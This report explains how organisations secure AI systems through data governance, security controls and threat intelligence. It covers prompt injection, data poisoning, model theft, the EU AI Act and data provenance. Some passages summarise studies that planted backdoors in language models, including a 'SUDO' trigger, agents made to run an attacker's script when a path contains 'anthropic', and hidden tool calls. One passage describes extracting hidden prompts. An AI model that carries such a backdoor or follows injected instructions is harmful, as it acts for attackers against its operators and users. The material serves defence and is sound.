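# Securing AI systems inside an organisation: data governance, security controls and predictive threat intelligence

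## What has to be protected and the three functions that protect it

AI security is the practice of protecting AI systems from people who want to steal from them, corrupt them, disable them or use them in ways their owners forbid. An AI system is a model together with the data, software, accounts and tools through which people use it. Organisations rely on three functions to keep these systems secure. Data governance determines which data a system may use. Security controls prevent, detect or limit attacks, and threat intelligence collects and analyses information about attackers.

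A model is a large mathematical function. Its developers run a training program that uses a great many examples to adjust the function's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. They do not write the rules by hand. Some models score or classify things, such as loan applications or suspicious payments. Generative models, including the large language models behind chatbots, produce text, images or code. Ordinary software around the model may look up documents and give them to the model along with the user's question (retrieval), or connect the model to tools so that it can send messages and change records. A system that uses tools this way is an AI agent.

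Much of an AI system has the same weaknesses as any software, but two features are peculiar to AI. First, a model learns its decision logic from data, so anyone who can change the data can change the logic, according to joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and its American, British and New Zealand counterparts. Second, a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the site's database. Weaknesses in AI systems are also harder to fix. Some are inherent to the model or its training data, according to the NIST draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile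 for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), so it may not be possible to patch them once they are found.

### The parts an attacker can reach

An insurer's staff might handle claims with an AI assistant that reads letters from the public, looks up policy documents and can draft payments. An attacker would have at least seven things to target.

| Part | What it is | What an attacker gains |
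|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples the model learned from | Private records, if the attacker can read it; influence over the model's behaviour, if the attacker can change it |
| Model weights | The numbers that training produced | A working copy of the model, and the chance to retrain it until it no longer refuses anything |
| Retrieved documents | Files and web pages the system looks up for each question | A place to plant false facts or hidden instructions without touching the model |
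| Prompts | The operator's standing instructions and the users' questions | Commercial know-how, a guide to the restrictions, and whatever staff have pasted in |
| Connected tools | Email, databases, payment systems | The power to act in the organisation's name |
| Credentials | Passwords and keys, for people and for software | Entry as a legitimate user, often to several of the other parts at once |
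| Logs | Records of questions, answers and actions | Copies of confidential conversations, or a way to erase the evidence |

Credentials and logs belong on the list even though they are not specific to AI. An attacker with a stolen administrator's key can expose the weights without any knowledge of machine learning.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' aims into four groups: making the system unavailable, making it give wrong results that suit the attacker, obtaining restricted information, and bypassing the owner's limits on use. The last matters mostly for generative AI. An attacker can pursue several of these aims through one part of the system. A planted document could make the insurer's assistant approve a bad claim, leak another customer's file, or repeat the same steps until staff stop using it.

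### The main kinds of attack

Data poisoning means planting data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. A spammer, for instance, might flood a mail provider with messages crafted to teach its filter that junk is harmless. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers tried this on Gmail with millions of emails, and that Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours in 2016. They consider poisoning difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. Strangers can gain that control when a model keeps learning from what they send it, as Gmail's filter and Tay did, or when its training data is scraped from the web. Some image datasets, for example, are lists of web addresses, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre reports that buying enough expired addresses to poison such a dataset often costs about $1,000, and in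 one case as little as $60. A closed set of the insurer's own claims records is much harder to poison, though not for an insider.

In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in text that an AI system reads, and the system follows them against its operator's wishes. A claimant could add a line in white type to a letter, telling the insurer's assistant to recommend full payment. Specialists call this indirect injection because the attacker never interacts with the assistant. The person harmed is often the user, who sees nothing odd. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types in the instructions. A jailbreak is a direct attack meant to get past a model's refusals. Other direct attacks try to extract the operator's hidden instructions. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which a few fixed requests, such as asking the model to repeat the whole conversation, recovered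 more than 60% of hidden prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

Model inversion uses a trained model to infer private data it was trained on. Someone with access to a face-recognition model might produce a likeness of a person whose photographs were in the training set, but inversion cannot directly reconstruct the photographs. Related attacks can recover exact details from language models, which memorise some passages. A well-chosen opening can lead a model to complete the text with a real email address or phone number. Membership inference reveals only whether a given record was in the training set, but that is enough to disclose a person's diagnosis if the set consists of patients with a rare disease.

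Researchers use the terms for these privacy attacks inconsistently. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, covers the extraction of sensitive features of training data from image, text and graph models. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, use "inversion" to mean recovering users' and operators' prompts, and find that common defences protect those prompts poorly. Wen, Liu and colleagues, in *SoK*, found no agreed formal definition even of data reconstruction. A claim that a product "resists inversion" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the testers tried to recover.

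Model theft is the copying of a model without its owner's consent, either by taking the file that holds the weights or by querying the model and using its answers to reproduce it. The second method is called model extraction. For example, a rival could send a paid translation service a million sentences and train its own model on the replies. Vassilev and colleagues cite proofs that extraction cannot produce an exact copy and that even a functionally equivalent one is NP-hard to obtain, which means that no efficient general method is known. These limits do not apply to someone who takes the file, and they may not matter to a thief who is content with a copy that performs about as well. Researchers have already used queries to work out internal dimensions and one layer of commercial language models, and such partial knowledge also makes other attacks easier.

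A supplier compromise reaches an organisation through a dataset, ready-made model, plug-in or other component that it gets from someone else. For example, a free model downloaded from a public repository might contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. Further training does not reliably remove backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues describe experiments in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning (extra training for a specific task) and additional safety training. Conventional scanning of a model file can catch some malicious code, but detecting a backdoor in the weights requires other methods because the backdoor is a pattern of numbers.

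Agents are now drawing more of the attention. NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the taxonomy on November 9 that concentrates on attacks against them. (The new draft writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition has "AI".)

### The three functions

Data governance covers which data may be used, by whom, for what and for how long. A chief data officer usually leads it, although in many companies legal or privacy staff do the work. At the insurer, governance staff decide whether old medical reports may be used for training. They also record each dataset's provenance, meaning where it came from and every change since. The security team needs those records to know what to protect most strictly, and intelligence analysts to know which outside sources and suppliers to watch.

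Security controls are meant to stop an attack, reveal it or limit the damage. The chief information security officer (CISO) is normally responsible for them. Some are technical, such as a rule that the claims assistant can draft a payment but not send it. Others are procedures, such as a second person's approval for large sums. Controls also produce logs and alerts, from which analysts can see what attackers are trying and the data officer can see who has used which data, including uses that the policy does not allow.

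Threat intelligence identifies who is likely to attack, how, and what traces the attack would leave. Analysts inside the security team usually do this work, or an outside firm sells it as a service. Predictive threat intelligence also estimates which attacks or weaknesses will matter next. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argue that conventional threat intelligence was not designed for AI-specific risks and needs new kinds of indicators of compromise, the traces that suggest an attack. Analysts give the CISO warnings and priorities, and tell the data officer which datasets or suppliers no longer deserve trust.

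Suppose researchers warn that a public dataset contains planted records. An analyst at the insurer sees the warning, checks the provenance records and finds that one fraud model was trained on that dataset. The security team takes the model out of service and checks the logs to see whether anyone had exploited it. Without provenance records, the analyst could not tell whether the warning applied to any of the insurer's models.

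A theoretical argument supports continuing the intelligence function after the controls are in place. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof in support of a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Practitioners already had a practical reason to keep monitoring, since new attacks appear all the time, but the proof is a further argument against treating AI security as a project with an end date.

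### Neighbouring subjects

"AI and cybersecurity" can mean securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, or resisting attackers who use AI. Megas and colleagues treat these as separate but overlapping areas. Defenders use AI to sort through alerts and find flaws in source code, for example. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gives two examples of attackers using AI. In one, a low-skilled attacker used commercial generative AI in February 2026 to exploit stolen passwords on a large scale, and in the other, a group of AI agents tested malware against security products.

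This report is about securing AI systems. It covers the use of AI by defenders and attackers only where that affects how AI systems are secured. A defensive AI tool is itself an AI system, with its own prompts and credentials to protect, and attackers who use AI work faster, which leaves less time to fix a weakness.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AI safety, which helps AI systems behave ethically, reliably and in line with human values, from AI security, which protects them from unauthorised use, disruption and tampering. The two overlap in practice because an attacker can use prompt injection to get a model to produce harmful content it would otherwise refuse to produce.

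### Training a model, adapting one or buying a service

How much an organisation can protect depends on how much of the system it holds. A developer trains its own models and holds nearly everything: the training data, the weights and the machines that run them. It can therefore inspect and fix more than anyone else. It also has the most to lose from theft, and its mistakes affect every customer who builds on the model.

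An adapter trains someone else's model further, or builds it into an application with its own documents and tools. It controls what it adds but inherits training data that it has probably never seen. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises such organisations to get assurances from the original developer about its data sources, and certification that the training data contained no known compromised data. These are worth asking for, but the certification cannot cover poisoned data that nobody has found.

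A buyer uses a finished service without seeing its weights or training data. It has less to secure than a developer does, but it is still responsible for part of the work. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) compares this to cloud computing, where the provider secures the infrastructure and customers secure their data, identities, settings and applications. Microsoft divides AI duties in much the same way. Even with a ready-made assistant, the customer manages how staff use it and secures the data that goes in and comes out. The vendor's security, however good, will not help much if the insurer gives a bought assistant access to every shared folder.

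These positions are a simplification. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) refers to 247 control objectives across five roles, from cloud provider to AI customer. One organisation can also hold several positions. AI News gives the example of a financial firm that fine-tunes an open model to detect fraud, which makes it both a developer and a system operator under the European standard on AI security. An AI laboratory that trains its own models may still buy its recruitment software. An organisation therefore needs to establish which position it holds for each system, and many have not done so. According to the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, when something fails the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application team blames the model.

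## Listing AI systems and deciding who answers for them

An organisation can work out its position only for the AI systems it knows about, so its first job is to make an inventory of every one it builds, adapts or buys. Each entry needs enough detail for someone to act on. If a supplier leaks its customers' keys, for example, an analyst needs to know which systems hold one of those keys. A spreadsheet of product names may satisfy an auditor but would not give the analyst that information.

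### What an entry records

Eight fields cover most needs. The entry below, with invented details, is for the insurer's claims assistant.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of motor claims; the claims operations manager deputises |
| Purpose | Summarise claimants' letters, find the relevant policy terms, draft payments for a handler to approve. Not for judging fraud |
| Model and supplier | A commercial language model, fixed version, through the supplier's cloud service. The insurer's own developers built the application |
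| Data read | Letters and attachments from the public (untrusted); policy documents; the file of the open claim. No medical reports |
| Actions allowed | Draft a reply; draft a payment of up to £5,000. Cannot send either |
| Credentials | One service account on the claims database; one key for the supplier's service, replaced every 90 days |
| Logs | Questions, retrieved documents, answers and drafts, kept for 12 months where the claims team cannot edit them |
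| Last review | 14 September 2026. Next in March 2027, or sooner if the model, data or tools change |

The owner should be someone with the authority to switch the system off. The description of the system's purpose should include what it is not for, because staff may start using it for things that were never approved. For example, staff who got approval for an assistant that summarises letters may be using it a year later to rank claimants by suspected fraud, without anyone having reviewed that use.

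The rows on data, actions and credentials together show roughly the worst that could happen. Anyone can write to the insurer, so anyone can send the model a hidden instruction. The result could be a false draft payment of up to £5,000, which a handler would have to notice. That estimate holds only if the service account cannot send payments, so whoever fills in the row should check the account's actual permissions rather than copy them from the design document.

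Listing uses usually works better than listing models. If the insurer's recruiters use the same language model as its claims staff, the two uses need separate entries because the data and the possible damage differ. AI features inside ordinary software also need entries, and they are easy to overlook because a vendor can switch one on in an update. A laboratory's inventory should also include unreleased models and the copies of weights that researchers save during training, wherever they are stored.

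Which AI systems to list is a matter of judgement. In their draft profile, Megas and colleagues deliberately leave "AI" undefined and give examples as broad as search engines, scheduling tools and expert systems. An inventory that broad would include many minor tools, such as spam filters. A workable compromise is to write a full entry for any system that reads confidential data, takes actions or affects decisions about people, and a single line for each of the others.

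Inventories also become outdated quickly, particularly those that rely on an annual questionnaire. A better method is to require an entry before staff can get things they need anyway. If the purchasing department will not pay for an AI tool without an entry, and the security team will not issue a credential without one, the list of approved systems stays mostly current with little extra work, although it will still omit tools that staff use without asking permission.

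### Finding the tools nobody declared

Shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without approval, leaves traces in records that most organisations already keep.

| Where to look | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Which work devices contact known AI services, and roughly how much they upload | Personal phones and home connections; services too new for the list; models that run on a laptop; AI features in approved software |
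| Sign-on logs | Which tools staff enter with a work account, and what access to mail or files they gave those tools | Accounts opened with a personal address; tools that use a key instead of a login |
| Browser data | Which sites and extensions staff use and, with some products, what they paste or upload | Browsers that the organisation does not manage; desktop and command-line tools |
| Expense records | Subscriptions that staff bought and claimed back | Free tools; AI bundled into a larger contract; anything bought in the last few weeks |

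Sign-on logs are probably the best place to start, because they are easy to search and show access that persists. For example, a note-taking tool that an employee connected to her calendar in March can still read the calendar in December, long after she stopped using the tool. Network records cover more activity but in less detail, because encryption normally hides what people typed. Browser monitoring can capture that text, so it is the most informative method and also the most intrusive. In many countries an employer has to assess the effect on privacy or consult staff before using it, and must then protect the confidential text it collects.

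The records are more useful together. An expense claim for a writing assistant with no matching entry in the sign-on logs suggests that someone is putting work documents into a personal account. Finding coding agents requires a separate check of developers' machines, because an agent that runs on a laptop under its user's credentials looks like that user in most logs.

None of these methods will find a claims handler who uses a chatbot on his own phone to translate a photo of a letter. The organisation can only learn about this by asking him, and he will answer honestly only if he expects no punishment. Some organisations therefore announce a period in which staff can declare their tools without being punished.

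An outright ban gives staff a clear rule, and blocking the best-known services stops casual use. A strict ban is right for some material, such as medical files or a laboratory's unreleased model weights. As a general policy, though, a ban does not remove the reason people use the tool. The handler still has a letter he cannot read. If the insurer blocks the chatbot on his work computer, he moves to a device where the insurer has no logs, and he has a reason to keep quiet if something goes wrong. Bans work better alongside an approved tool that does the same job and a process for requesting new tools that takes days instead of months.

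### Who sets the rules and who checks them

The owner named in the inventory is usually the manager who wanted the system. It is harder to decide who sets the security rules for all the systems and who checks that owners follow them. *Next steps to compliance* (2025), a set of answers from the EU training programme data.europa academy, states that there is no single acceptable structure and that the choice depends on the organisation's activities, sector, size, team and range of uses.

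An organisation can make one central team responsible for AI security. Few people understand both machine learning and security, and a central team lets every department use the ones the organisation has. The team also sees every system, so it can notice when three departments depend on the same weak plug-in. The usual problem is delay. If every request waits two months for the same five specialists, departments stop asking and start using AI systems without approval, and the team ends up causing the "shadow AI" it was meant to prevent. It can also be unclear how the team's responsibilities differ from those of the existing security office. If someone steals an AI agent's password, each team may assume that the other is dealing with it.

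Giving the work to the existing security office avoids that gap. The office already manages accounts, collects logs and responds to alarms at night, and many attacks on AI systems begin with an ordinary stolen credential. But it may lack experience with how models fail. Staff trained on conventional software might approve a poisoned model because a scan of its file found nothing wrong. The office also tends to put off AI work to deal with the day's emergencies.

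Business units can run their own AI security under common rules. They know what the data mean and the harm a wrong answer can do, and they can decide quickly. But a unit that approves its own systems has an interest in saying yes, and without outside checks, units end up treating the common rules as a form to fill in just before launch. Shared components, such as a model service that six units use, may also have no clear owner.

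For most companies a mixture seems best. The business owner answers for the use of the system, and the security office runs the shared controls, employs a few AI specialists and can suspend any system without the owner's consent. A laboratory has more reason for a dedicated central team, because its models are both its product and attackers' main target. In a firm of fifty people, one person will do all of this. Any organisation can test its arrangement by picking a system from the inventory and asking two people who may switch it off on a Sunday night. If they give different names, the organisation has not settled who has that authority.

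### Choosing a set of requirements

Whoever sets the rules rarely has to write them from scratch, because governments, standards bodies and industry groups publish frameworks, which are structured lists of what an organisation should achieve or do. There are different kinds of framework, so ranking them makes little sense. An organisation should first check what the law requires, then what its customers demand, and then choose a catalogue of controls for daily use.

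NIST's Cyber AI Profile builds on the agency's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a voluntary framework that groups desirable outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Megas and colleagues propose priorities for those outcomes in three focus areas: securing an organisation's own AI systems ("Secure"), using AI to defend the organisation ("Defend") and thwarting attackers who use AI ("Thwart"). The tables show the three areas side by side, so a security manager can see whether an outcome such as keeping an inventory of software matters more for one than for another. The draft is written for organisations that already have a cybersecurity programme and adds to that programme.

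The Profile is still unfinished. NIST published the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It planned to release an initial public draft during 2026, and held three more working sessions in April and May. In November, the NIST page for the *Cyber SI Profile*, as the project is now known, still gave its status as "Reviewing Comments". *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) notes that participants at a January workshop had raised concerns about the Profile's stability over time. An organisation can safely use the three focus areas for planning, but it would be unwise to build an audit around the draft's individual priorities.

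The control overlays are more concrete but even less complete. SP 800-53 is NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay adapts some of them to a particular situation. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five: using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, using a single agent, using several agents together, and developing AI. The project took its present name in October, after an executive order made "super intelligence" the official term. So far it has released a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay, in January 2026. In the outline, NIST (2026) assumes that the user already has the catalogue's baseline for moderate-impact systems in place, which is reasonable for a federal agency but demanding for a small company.

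ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI, and organisations can be certified as meeting it. *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), sold by Britain's standards body, BSI, is the European and UK adoption of the same text, with no change to the requirements. SureCloud, a compliance software vendor, counts 38 controls in nine groups. The organisation records whether each control applies, and why, in a Statement of Applicability. A control that is critical for a bank's credit models may be irrelevant to a firm that uses AI only to search its own documents, and auditors scrutinise exclusions that lack a good reason. The certificate is evidence that an organisation runs a process for managing its AI, but not that any particular model can withstand an attack.

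The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is the most detailed of the four and is ready for use. It had 243 controls in 18 domains when it appeared in 2025, and the current version, from July 2026, has 247, also in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). Thirteen of the controls form a domain on model security, which covers topics such as poisoning, prompt injection and the protection of weights. Guidance for each of the Alliance's five roles helps an organisation pick out the controls that apply to it. The matrix comes with a 320-item questionnaire, and an organisation can publish its answers in the Alliance's registry or pay for an outside audit. Published answers help buyers compare vendors, but they are self-reported.

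The insurer could work from the matrix now, starting with the controls for its role, and seek ISO certification if corporate clients start asking for it. A company that already reports to its board in Cybersecurity Framework terms has more reason to wait for the finished Profile.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU AI Act is law, and it applies to organisations outside Europe that sell AI systems there. Its main data and security duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The insurer's motor claims assistant is probably not high-risk, but a model that prices a person's life insurance is. The inventory is a good place to record that classification. Most duties fall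 on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

Article 10 is about data. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires data governance suited to the system's purpose for the data used in training, validation and testing. The provider has to deal with:

- design choices, and assumptions about what the data measure
- how it collected the data and where they came from, including the original purpose of collecting any personal data
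- preparation, such as labelling and cleaning
- whether the data are sufficient and suitable, and how to fill any gaps
- biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and measures against them

The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. If developers build a system without training a model, these rules cover only its test data. Article 10 is mainly about quality and discrimination, but a provider that can document where its data came from also has much of what it needs to trace poisoned records.

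The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to keep an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and to resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures against data poisoning, tampering with ready-made components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The article does not mention prompt injection, but its wording on inputs and altered outputs seems broad enough to cover it.

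What this duty requires depends largely on how "appropriate" is interpreted. Providers have to declare their accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but Article 15 sets no comparable measure for security. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models. Technical standards should eventually make the duty more precise, but they are late.

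The delay is one reason the EU moved the deadlines. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) postpones the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in Annex I products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation does not postpone the security duty in Article 55 of the AI Act, which has applied to developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025.

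The high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A system qualifies if the first unit of its type and model went on sale or into service before that date, so later copies of an unchanged design are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. An inventory for a company selling in Europe therefore needs two more fields, for the date of first release and for design changes since then. Without them, the company may be unable to show that an older system is exempt.

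The amended Act also requires a provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model, tools or components. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. For an adapter, the requirement gives legal force to the sort of assurances about training data that the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends requesting.

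### The paperwork objection

A common complaint is that the many frameworks overlap, so security staff describe the same safeguard five times instead of improving it. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union partly accept this in the Omnibus, which refers to "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected" and lets the Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation. A high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act.

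Organisations can cut the duplication themselves by mapping one control to several frameworks. Access enforcement, for example, makes a system refuse requests its user has no right to make. SP 800-53 lists it as AC-03. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* links it to three of the matrix's controls, one each under data, identity and model security, and its companion page on *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* links it to two controls in the ISO standard, A.9.2 and A.9.4. At the insurer, access enforcement would let the claims assistant read only the open claim and stop it from sending payments. The security team tests the control once, keeps the settings and the log of refused requests, and uses the same evidence for each framework.

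This works well for technical controls and less well elsewhere. A.9.2 covers processes for responsible use, and A.9.4 covers keeping a system to its intended purpose. A log of refused requests supports both, but an ISO auditor will also want to see the process. Bregkou finds a full match in ISO/IEC 42001 for 145 of the matrix's 247 controls, or 59%. Since the ISO standard has only 38 controls, many of those matches must pair a specific measure with a broad requirement on the same subject. The share is 20% for the EU AI Act and 7% for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an older and more general guide. These percentages measure how much of the matrix each framework covers, so a company that has implemented the whole matrix cannot use them to work out how much of the Act it has satisfied.

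More careful mappings record how requirements relate. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) uses a NIST method that classifies two requirements as equal, one containing the other, partly overlapping or unrelated. Staff can then see what work remains after they reuse the evidence. Someone also has to keep the mapping current. Open Security Architecture's page, for example, covers the 243-control version of the matrix, which the Alliance has since replaced.

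## Controlling the data that AI systems learn from and read

Data governance has to cover both the data a model learned from and the documents the system looks up while running. *AI Data Security* (2025) is a good starting point. The US National Security Agency wrote this guidance with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and the Australian, British and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's figures on expired web addresses come from the same document.

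The agencies deal with three risk areas: the data supply chain, meaning data that someone else collected; maliciously modified, or poisoned, data; and data drift, a change over time between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. They recommend ten steps:

1. Use reliable sources and track provenance.
2. Verify integrity in storage and transport.
3. Sign revisions digitally.
4. Use trusted computing infrastructure.
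5. Classify data and control access.
6. Encrypt it.
7. Store it securely.
8. Use privacy-preserving techniques.
9. Delete it securely.
10. Keep reassessing the risks.

An organisation can work through these in the order it handles data, from approving a source to deleting the last copy. The guidance is most useful for the early stages. It has little on retrieval, and its deletion step covers only storage drives.

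### Approving sources

Whoever approves a source needs to know who can change it. Only a few employees can change the insurer's own closed claims. If the insurer buys a set of repair costs, it also depends on the seller's controls. Almost anyone can add to text on the public web. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe three ways this can go wrong.

- **Lists of addresses.** To guard against attackers who buy expired addresses, curators can publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, for each item. Users then discard any download whose hash does not match.
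- **Snapshots.** Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make edits just before the copy and have them preserved even if editors soon undo them. One analysis estimated that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The site can copy pages in random order, or freeze edits until someone has reviewed them.
- **Crawled pages.** A general crawl of the web has no curator and no original version to compare with. A developer can accept a caption for an image only if the same pair appears on many sites, which forces an attacker to alter many of them.

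The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to check crawled data to avoid using it until better safeguards exist. An insurer training its own fraud model can follow that advice, but a laboratory building a general language model mostly cannot, because it needs far more text than trusted sources provide.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Their paper is titled *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

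Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on proportionally more text, so the largest had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times.

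Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then several hundred random word fragments. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

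In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This undercuts the joint guidance's recommendation to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison. However, further training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model's language.

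The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little harm, and the team did not test whether backdoors planted in the original training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic adds that attackers' main difficulty was always getting their text into the training data. Work in 2026 addressed both points.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text planted in public comments would reach a training set. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of a sample of 181,857 crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try nearly 190,000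 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. That is a lot of work by hand but feasible with automated posting.

Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. In the tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish attacks like the one in the 250-document study but left about two-thirds of planted claims, such as praise for one brand over another. Later training on clean instructions weakened the brand preferences, more so in larger models.

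More harmful behaviour seems to require more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) used fine-tuning to teach a 4-billion-parameter agent to make hidden tool calls. The backdoor never formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but it became common from about 1,000. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned only the original training text, then built agents with clean data. They wanted the agent to download and run an attacker's script whenever it saw a file path containing "anthropic", a word likely to appear on Anthropic's machines.

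Their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, did this on 92.7% of test prompts, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. This took roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a rarer trigger, the success rate was 1.4%. The results therefore do not show that 250 documents can make an agent run malicious commands. But the backdoor survived later training on clean data, and the agents' scores on ordinary tests did not reveal it. The most effective poison was plain prose, such as a technical note stating that a certain path calls for a certain command, which is hard for a filter to detect.

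### Why spot checks find so little

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents in a collection of one million, and an inspector reads 1,000 of them at random. The inspector has about a 22% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, given by 1 − (1 − 0.00025)^1000. Raising that chance to 95% would require reading about 12,000 documents. If the inspector recognises only half the poisoned documents, the chance of detecting at least one in a sample of 1,000 is about 12%.

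Finding one poisoned document also leaves the other 249 in place. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor. An inspector relying only on random reading would have to read about 60% of the collection to reduce the number from 250 to 100.

Poisoned documents are easier to find when the insurer knows where its documents came from. Suppose all 250 poisoned documents came in a batch of 5,000 from a new supplier. One in twenty is then poisoned, so reading 100 documents chosen at random from the batch finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^100, which is over 99%. The insurer can then remove the whole batch, provided that its records show which documents belong to it. It could also have refused the supplier without reading any of the documents.

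Approving data sources works only if the poisoned data is concentrated in a few of them. When poisoned comments are scattered across thousands of respectable websites, there is no single supplier to reject. Approving sources therefore protects an insurer's fraud model much better than a laboratory's language model trained on web text. The laboratory has to screen all its data automatically and also limit what the finished model can do. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, because no filter can guarantee clean data.

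### Recording, classifying and signing data

A provenance record should let staff trace a model back to its datasets and a dataset forward to every model trained on it. For each dataset, it should list the source, the date, the approver and every later change. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not alter old ones. Each lasting change to the data, such as cropping an image, gets a new entry. The ledger can also supply much of the evidence that Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

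Staff next label data by sensitivity. This classification determines who may use the data and how strongly to protect it. The agencies advise that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. If the claims assistant summarises a medical report, the summary is as confidential as the report, even when a handler pastes it into an email.

Labels also help the insurer decide where to use privacy techniques that have drawbacks. Masking replaces real names and numbers with realistic false ones. Differential privacy adds a measured amount of noise, which sets a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one person but usually makes the model less accurate. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model while each keeps most of its data on its own systems.

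The insurer can then protect the approved dataset by computing its hash on approval and again before each training run. If a single character has changed, the hashes will differ. An attacker who can replace both the dataset and the stored hash would still pass this check, so the approver also signs the hash digitally with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but an attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature. Whoever later revises the dataset signs the revision too. The agencies recommend signature methods that would withstand attack by a quantum computer. If the database fails its certificate check, they advise stopping the training run and auditing everything.

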